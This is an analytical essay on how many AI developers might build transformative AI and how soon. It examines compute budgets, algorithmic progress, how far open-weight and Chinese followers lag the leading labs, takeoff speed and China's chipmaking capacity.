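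Smaller rivals may also decide that renting out chips pays better than competing. SpaceX, the developer in fifth place, agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second to Anthropic, one of the leaders, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX has kept training its own models.

*The Intelligence Consolidation* compares AI with chip manufacturing, where the cost of building a leading factory has risen about a thousandfold since the early 1970s. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make what were then advanced chips. By 2020, only three could make the most advanced ones. The other 23 fell behind even though chips of any given quality became much cheaper over the same period.

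### Whether better algorithms favour large developers

Cheaper chips help any developer that can buy them, but better algorithms may help large developers more than small ones, even when everyone knows about them. One study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model, individually or in groups, and measured how much extra compute it needed to do equally well. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

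Most of the rest seems to come from changes whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained a range of models using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all improvements. A developer training at a very small scale, around 10^16 operations, might have gained only 20-fold.

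The estimates extrapolate a long way, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and frontier models have many thousands of times more. The experiments also leave out changes since 2023, such as training models to reason at length before answering. But the estimates do suggest that the effect is small between close rivals. From 10^16 operations to the largest scale considered, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. Spread over a decade, that would have given a developer with ten times its rival's compute an extra advantage of less than 10% a year. A well-funded follower would hardly notice at that rate, but a university laboratory would fall far behind because its budget is thousands of times smaller.

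*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale but suggests another possible cause. Researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. If so, the bias towards large scale could weaken once compute stops growing, as researchers look for methods that work at the scale they have.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with each model's training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, a modest gain compared with the growth in compute.

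Methods mattered much more for lower scores on the test. Among ten major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score fell 50-fold. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of slow progress at small scale, because the two studies measure different things. Mertens and colleagues count everything that raises a score, including better data, fine-tuning and help from a stronger "teacher" model, while Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested changes to the model's design and training. A small developer can therefore improve quickly, partly by drawing on the work of large ones, and still have little chance of training the best model.

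Their figures for the frontier use Meta's Llama 2 as the leading model in the first period, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and used far more compute. Starting from a weaker and smaller model exaggerates how much compute at the frontier grew, and probably how much of the improvement came from that growth.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Suppose the cost of training the first transformative model falls by a factor r each year, and every developer's budget grows by a factor g. Measured against the cost of the target, each budget then grows by a factor of rg a year. If the leader has budget B1 and a follower has B2, the follower arrives later by

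ln(B1/B2) ÷ ln(rg) years

If r and g are both 3, budgets grow ninefold a year relative to the target. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget therefore reaches the target about 1.05 years after the leader.

The number of developers depends on how unequal budgets are. Suppose the number with a budget of at least B is proportional to B^(−a). If a is 1, the second-largest budget is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on. A developer arrives within w years of the leader if its budget is at least 1/(rg)^w of the leader's, so the number that do so, counting the leader, is

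(rg)^(aw)

If a is 1 and r and g are still 3, there would be 3 developers within half a year and 9 within a year.

The value of r is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large models implies that algorithms improve about 2.1-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.49 for cheaper chips gives an r of about 3. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress gives about 5, and the slow progress at very small scale gives about 2. The table shows how much the choice of r matters when a is 1.

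| Cost of target falls by (r) | Budgets grow by (g) | Delay for a follower with a tenth of the budget | Developers within half a year | Developers within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.05 years | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.8 years | 4 | 17 or 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 years | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 (no growth) | 2.1 years | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 (no growth) | 3.3 years | 1 or 2 | 2 |

The 9 in the first row matches the number of companies that were within about a year of the leaders in late 2026, but largely by coincidence. Real budgets at the top are more equal than the formula implies. In Epoch's estimates, the fifth-placed company has 35% of OpenAI's compute, compared with 20% under the formula. If training budgets are roughly proportional to compute, and r and g are both 3, all five companies would arrive within half a year of each other.

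The formula doesn't include the date of transformative AI. If r, g and a are the same, the same number of developers build it within a year of the first, whether the first does so in 2029 or 2039. A delay can change the number only by changing r, g, a or the window w in which followers still matter.

A delay can change a if developers' budgets grow at different rates. Suppose r is 3 and the leader's budget grows fourfold a year, while a follower starts with a tenth as much and grows its budget threefold a year. If the leader reaches the target in two years, the follower arrives 1.3 years later. If the leader needs six years, the gap is 1.8 years, because the ratio between the two budgets has had longer to grow. In this case, a later date means fewer developers close behind the leader, the opposite of what the argument for early AI assumes. If followers' budgets grow faster than the leader's,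 a later date means more developers close behind.

### Four reasons why transformative AI might come late

A forecaster who knows only that transformative AI will come late can't tell whether the field of developers will be larger, because that depends on what causes the delay.

Transformative AI might come late because it needs an enormous amount of compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a developer willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars could probably do a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about ten thousand times as large as GPT-4's. The run would need about 6 gigawatts of power. Epoch guessed that the best-supplied company might control a third of the power available to AI data centres in the United States, in which case at most two others could have as much.

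If even that isn't enough, budgets can't keep growing at their recent rate. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leading developers have used up the spare compute, fourfold annual growth would require the world to more than double that spending every year. A lower g would lengthen the gaps between developers, and some would drop out, as most chip manufacturers did. *The Intelligence Consolidation* predicts that only a few AI companies will survive if larger models keep paying off. In this case a late date probably means fewer companies, although a government could replace one that drops out.

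The effect is different if developers have enough compute but lack an idea. While they look for it, chips improve and budgets grow. By the time someone finds it, the leader may be able to afford the necessary training run many times over. If the leader could afford it 20 times over and a is 1, 20 developers already have enough money to train the model.

How many of them do so quickly depends on how fast the idea spreads. Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers now guard their methods, which mostly reach rivals when employees change jobs. That may not take long in California, where employers can't enforce non-compete clauses. Large developers might still be first to recognise the idea's value. If its benefits appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, a small laboratory could test it and miss them. Even so, a missing idea is the strongest reason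 to expect more developers if transformative AI arrives late, though it also makes those developers hardest to predict.

A collapse in investment would delay transformative AI by reducing budget growth, g. With r at 3 and no budget growth, the example gives three developers within a year of the leader, down from nine. Because a follower's budget no longer grows, it has to wait for the cost of reaching the target to fall. That wait could be even longer, because Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress too.

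A collapse would hit companies that depend on outside money hardest. Google and Meta have other profits to draw on, but Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of the five largest cloud and technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year, so they would also have to cut back if lenders lost confidence. The chips would remain, and if Anthropic defaulted on its lease, for example, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. A newcomer could then start with cheap second-hand compute, so the developers that eventually build transformative AI might not be the ones that led before the collapse.

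Plenty of companies would probably still make useful models. In "The Plateau", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, American investment stalls and small, cheap models spread, many of them suited to local languages and running on local machines. But most companies making such models would be no closer to building transformative AI.

Finally, the leaders could slow down on purpose. In the example, if they stop just short of the target for a year while their followers carry on, eight other developers catch up with them. A two-year pause would in theory produce 81 developers, which is not believable because far fewer companies are trying to build frontier models. The calculation is more realistic for the first months of a pause, because several companies are only months behind the leaders.

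A limit on training compute that applied to everyone would hold the leaders and their nearest rivals at the same level, but it wouldn't keep the number of developers small. Suppose an agreement capped the number of operations in any training run, and chips kept getting 49% better per dollar each year. After five years, a run at the cap would cost about a seventh as much. If the number of developers who can afford a run is inversely proportional to its cost (a = 1), seven times as many could then afford one, even if nobody's budget had grown. Better algorithms would also let each run produce a more capable model. Unless the limit also covered chip purchases, the leaders could stockpile chips and use them for larger runs when it ended.

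### How long followers still matter

The window w is the time after the first developer reaches transformative AI when another developer's arrival still matters. It is longer in a slow takeoff, because the leader takes longer to gain a lead that others can't close. The number of relevant developers therefore depends partly on how timelines affect takeoff speed, and people who have studied that effect disagree about it.

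Altman expected takeoff to be slower if timelines were short, because there would be less of a compute overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists several ways in which the supply of compute could jump later, including a breakthrough in computing technology and a sudden increase in the money available. A formula from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why this would matter. It represents an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them:

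capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a breakthrough raises A from 10 to 100. A developer with T at 100 goes from 1,000 to 10,000. A developer with T at 20 goes from 200 to 400, and has to acquire more compute before it can benefit further. The same breakthrough therefore causes a much faster takeoff if a lot of compute is already available.

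Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* reaches the opposite conclusion about timelines. It argues that takeoff is likely to be slower if AI comes later, which would probably make it easier for institutions to respond. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests one reason. In its model, takeoff is significantly faster if AGI needs less compute, which would also bring AGI sooner. The model's central estimate was that AGI would need 10^36 operations using the algorithms of 2020. If that estimate were about 10^31 instead, the model would give a 40% chance that AI goes from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it in less than a year, and a 70% chance that this takes less than three years.

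Both sides can be right because they are considering different kinds of delay. Altman's reasoning applies when the task's difficulty stays the same while compute accumulates, as it would during a pause or the search for a missing idea. A government that delays transformative AI by banning large training runs may therefore make takeoff faster. The compute-centric reasoning applies when the delay is evidence that the task is harder than people thought. A forecaster who predicts a later date because larger models have disappointed should expect a slower takeoff.

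Recent figures don't clearly support Altman's view that the compute overhang is small now. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had found a much better algorithm then, it could in principle have rented several times as much compute as it had. If the leading developers start using most of the spare compute over the next few years, they will be less able to suddenly increase their compute around 2030 than they are today.

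The number of developers in the example depends heavily on which view is right. Suppose a slow takeoff gives followers a year and a fast one gives them three months, with r and g at 3 and a at 1. The number of developers is then nine in a slow takeoff and one or two in a fast one. On Altman's view, early AI comes with a slow takeoff, so there would be nine developers. On Forethought's, it comes with a fast takeoff, so only one or two would matter, but they would have only three months to reach any agreement. These numbers assume that r and g stay constant. If the leader's own AI speeds up the leader's research and the leader keeps the results private, fewer developers will keep up in either case.

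The argument for early AI works only if the group of developers is small and has time to coordinate. In the example, budgets would have to be much more unequal for both to be true. If a were 0.5, making the second-largest budget a quarter of the largest, only three developers would fall within a year-long window. By comparison, Google DeepMind probably had about nine-tenths as much compute as OpenAI in December 2025.

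## How quickly followers catch up with the leaders

In the example above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability about a year later, because it has to wait for costs to fall. Real followers catch up faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four to seven months earlier, depending on the test. Followers can catch up faster than their budgets alone would allow because they can download, copy, buy or rediscover much of what the leaders have worked out.

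### How capabilities reach other developers

Followers can catch up most directly by using a model whose weights have been released. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) reports that most Chinese developers publish their weights, and that people have built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

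Downloading a model's weights doesn't provide the chips, data or staff used to produce it. If a company published the weights of a transformative model, many more people could use it, but hardly any more organisations could train its successor. An agreement to slow down further training would still need the same few parties, but it wouldn't affect the copies already in circulation.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Distillation requires fairly little text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens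 (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation passes on narrow skills better than broad ability. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. A model with 7 billion parameters distilled from it scored 93% on the mathematics test but only 49% on the science test. Developers who use distillation still have to do their own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

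That guess fits the measured lags surprisingly well. In the earlier formula, with r and g both at 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 12.6 months behind. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, the delay falls to 6.6 months, and a cut to a fifth brings it down to 3.8 months. The inputs are rough, so the match could be luck.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks distillation gets too much attention. Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, such as a simulated software project that checks the model's work automatically. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Followers therefore get some of the leaders' training material through ordinary trade.

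Followers also copy methods, sometimes with little published information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several developers built their own reasoning models within months. Once rivals know that a method works, they know where to put their effort, but they still have to run experiments to find out how to make it work. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Even a rival that knew the whole method on the day of release might need three months to train its model, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

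Staff who leave a leader for a follower bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. But staff also move from followers to leaders, and the leaders pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. The leaders can also study their followers' open models and published research.

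Theft could give followers more than any of these. Stolen weights are about as useful as downloaded ones, but a thief might also get an unreleased model, its training code and the records of past experiments. The thief would still need compute to improve on what was stolen. Nobody can easily tell how much theft affects the measured lags, because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to publicise it.

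Some followers would have made most of their progress on their own, and leaders can do little to prevent this kind of catching up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's progress is its skill and experience, since its GLM models go back to 2021. DeepSeek has invented training methods. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's observation that some Chinese companies began building such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to approach the best open models.

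### How a score gap becomes a lag in months

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into one score. Researchers can measure how far behind a model is by finding when a leading model first beat its score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scores 157.3. The first leading model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6, on 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind.

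Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's speed gives almost the same answer. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, closing the gap takes about four and a half months. Kimi K3's own score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, which is equivalent to roughly two months of progress at the frontier.

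Because the scores are uncertain, the measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of three months behind the leading models since January 2023. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if their scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the year so far and found the last date when no leading model was significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

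Government testers instead look for an older model with similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. In a simulated multi-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

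The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months (90% interval for the unrounded 3.5: 1.1 to 5.3) |
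| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement about the lag remains even when everyone tests the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026, a lag of four months, but similar overall to one from December 2025, a lag of six. Epoch AI's general scores put it nearly seven months behind. Z.ai had specialised in coding, and followers can be much closer in the skills they concentrate on.

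Kimi K3 shows that comparing models on a single skill can be misleading. It beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China's lag had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. On 41 tasks involving flaws in a web browser, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

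### What the measurements leave out

All these lags are measured from release to release, so they leave out the time a leader has a finished model before releasing it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues put this delay at 218 days for GPT-4. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5. With a 114-day delay, a follower that seems four months behind could be almost eight months behind the leader's in-house model. The gap would be smaller if the follower also waited before releasing its own model. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

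In CAISI's results on the browser test, including a restricted model nearly doubles the American lead over GLM-5.2, from 19 points to 36. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, and the best publicly available American model in the comparison scored 41%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users, scored 57%. Companies may have other models that no outsider has tested, and public measurements can't show how far ahead those are.

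Followers may also do better on well-known tests than in real work, because they have more reason to train for them. Lambert thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to be seen as close behind, though he also considers their models strong. CAISI found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 42% and 78%. The private test may be harder, which would also spread the scores out. But GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, even though Z.ai had said GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7.

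A month of lag now represents more progress than it used to. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year, so a four-month lag equaled 2 points. The frontier now rises by 14 points a year, so the same lag equals almost 5 points. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged Kimi K3 to be about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

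The change is easier to picture with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. On tests by the evaluation organisation METR, time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, which means that they double about every 3.6 months. If D is the doubling time and L the lag, both in months, the leader's time horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of

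2^(L/D)

| Lag | Time horizons double every 7 months | Time horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times as long | 2.2 times as long |
| 7 months | 2 times as long | 3.8 times as long |

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR (2026) and covers 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, if the leader can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, a follower four months behind can do 11-hour tasks, and one seven months behind can do 6-hour tasks. The follower four months behind would have to cut its lag to about two months to keep the same ratio of task lengths as under the slower rate. The comparison assumes that followers go through the same stages as the leaders at the same speed, only later.

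### Whether followers are getting closer

The lag has not fallen steadily since 2023. The table below applies the stricter rule to Epoch AI's scores. It lists the leading open model at six points in time and shows when the frontier first passed each model's score.

| Open-weight model | Release | First frontier model with a higher score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.1 months |
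| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

A follower's lag is shortest when it releases a new model, so its average lag is longer than these figures. Open models were much further behind before the period in the table. Llama 3.1 was the first open model to score higher than GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Under Epoch AI's more lenient rule, the lag was 14 months, because DeepSeek-V2 had come within about a point of GPT-4 by then. The lag then shrank to almost nothing, partly because frontier progress was slow, and grew again once reasoning models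 sped up that progress.

Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models take to catch up has halved from one era of AI to the next. They divide the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each era. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

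Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues date the end of the reasoning gap to an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. Epoch AI's index puts the original R1 ahead of o1-preview in January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out. If the gap closed then, the time to catch up has not fallen. Cloutier and colleagues also measure the time followers take to match a model that the leaders soon replace. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

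The best evidence that followers are getting closer comes from AISI, which found that open models from January to September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity, and the 2026 models by 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI later measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 7 months, which doesn't continue the trend, but it used a different method. Followers are much closer to the leaders than they were in 2023, but probably further behind than at the start of 2025.

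The lag of the best follower is also a poor measure of how many other companies are close to it. In July and August 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Meta all released models that score between 155.2 and 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. That range amounts to no more than two months of progress at the frontier's pace. The number of companies just behind the best follower could therefore grow while that follower's lag stays the same.

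### Whether leaders can lengthen the lag

If a leader keeps its best model internal, rivals lose their easiest source for distillation and may not even learn that the new capability is possible. The leader can also use the model to speed up its own research. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. Rivals could still learn the leader's methods from departing staff or through theft, or have the same ideas themselves.

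A leader that keeps its models internal gives up sales that help pay for compute. Keeping them internal also makes an agreement to slow down harder to monitor, because rivals and governments can't measure how far ahead the leader is if it never releases its strongest models.

The leaders could achieve less by opposing open-weight releases, since they already keep the weights of their best models private. Their followers mostly decide whether such releases happen, and some have become less open while others have become more so. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026, though it planned open versions later. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1.

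If all developers that publish their models stopped doing so, companies that adapt other people's models would lose the most. The leaders' most likely rivals train their own models and would lose less, though they also learn from each other's releases. Fewer organisations would be able to use a nearly leading model, but the number able to build one would fall only slightly.

### Comparing the lag with the length of takeoff

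A lag of four to seven months could be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how long takeoff lasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, AI that automates AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time a follower four months behind reaches the same point, the leader has made another 40 months' worth of ordinary progress, and it may be too late for the follower to matter. Any agreement would have to be among developers that were within weeks of each other when takeoff began.

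If takeoff lasts three years instead, a follower seven months behind takes part in more than four-fifths of it. The leaders then can't keep development slow for long unless Moonshot, Alibaba, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Meta also slow down. All five were about four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index in the summer of 2026.

As in the budget example, a later date for transformative AI doesn't by itself add anyone to this group. A delay brings in more developers only if lags shrink, takeoff gets longer, or new companies reach the position today's followers hold. Lags have not clearly shrunk since early 2025, and how a delay affects takeoff depends on what causes the delay. The most likely of the three is that new companies reach the followers' position, since Moonshot and DeepSeek both did so within about three years of being founded.

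## China and other governments as later developers

Two of the newest companies close behind the leaders, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are Chinese. A long delay may change where developers come from, and whether they are companies or governments, more than how many there are. In 2022, Campos and Ace expected both changes after 2030. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill take the idea further, comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

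### Who leads in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Taylor and MacAskill think that if full automation comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI. Governments would have had little time to prepare, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI would exist.

If transformative AI comes by 2035, they still expect the United States to lead, but they see a substantial possibility that China will, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project might also have overtaken today's leaders by then. By 2045, they think the two countries are about equally likely to be in front. They don't estimate the number of developers for any of the three dates.

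Both authors also guess how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the common assumption in Washington that the first country to build AGI will gain such a lead, and that it could be permanent. Taylor and MacAskill do not treat it as certain. Their odds, which assume that humans keep control of AI, are:

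| Full automation by the end of | US rather than China wins the race (MacAskill) | Any country gains a decisive advantage (MacAskill) | China gains one (Taylor) | US gains one (Taylor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| 2035 | 80% | 75% | 30% | 55% |
| 2045 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 35% |

MacAskill's 50% for 2045 is the chance that China wins the race, while Taylor's 50% is the chance that China gains a decisive advantage. A country can win without gaining one. If a decisive advantage is equally likely whichever country wins, MacAskill's figures imply that China's chance of gaining one is 5% in 2027, 15% in 2035 and 30% in 2045. Taylor's estimates for China are about twice as high for the first two dates and well above MacAskill's for the third. Their estimates for the United States are within about five percentage points of each other for all three dates.

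The paper warns against relying on these numbers. It uses them to estimate how good the future would be if humans kept control, and the 2035 scenario came out best. But it says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

The assumption about China strongly affects the result. Taylor puts the risk that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources at 24% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. The 2045 figure is high mainly because Taylor thinks a Chinese decisive advantage would lead to this outcome about half the time. If the two countries' odds were the same in 2045 as in 2035, Taylor's method would put the 2045 risk at about 19%, the lowest of the three years.

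With more time, Chinese companies could overtake Western ones, and China could learn to make advanced chips. The note also predicts that a later takeoff would depend more on building chips and less on improving software, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. Despite these reasons, one reader objected that the note barely explains why the United States would lose its lead, and asked whether the authors simply expected its luck to run out.

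### How far behind China is in chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, because each one is also much weaker. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

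Huawei's chip output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign memory before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

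Chinese factories will probably make far more of this memory by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, up from 880,000 in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

The processors themselves are harder to improve because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They can make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times, but this is slow and expensive.

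*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to suggest that China could make immersion DUV machines, the better kind of DUV machine, on a commercial scale by the mid-2030s and EUV machines by the late 2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), published a month later, contrasts this forecast with news that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company had delivered its first five, which chip factories were testing.

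The forecast was about commercial scale, so these deliveries don't refute it. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) puts Chinese production at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China also has an EUV prototype, but it had not made any chips by August. In October Chinese sources announced further progress on EUV, though in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) was sceptical that China was close to catching up. The DUV deliveries are a reason to move the forecast somewhat earlier, but an industry that can supply the whole country would need far more than five machines under test.

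### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese companies are about seven months behind in models, on average, a much smaller gap than in chips. Besides Huawei chips, they use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented abroad or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

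AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. China would then have a fifth of the United States' compute. In the earlier worked example, where compute budgets grow ninefold a year relative to the compute needed to reach the target, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute reaches it about nine months later, which is close to the measured lag. The match is partly luck, because the example treats each country as a single developer and ignores distillation, but it suggests that China's total compute matters more than Huawei's output.

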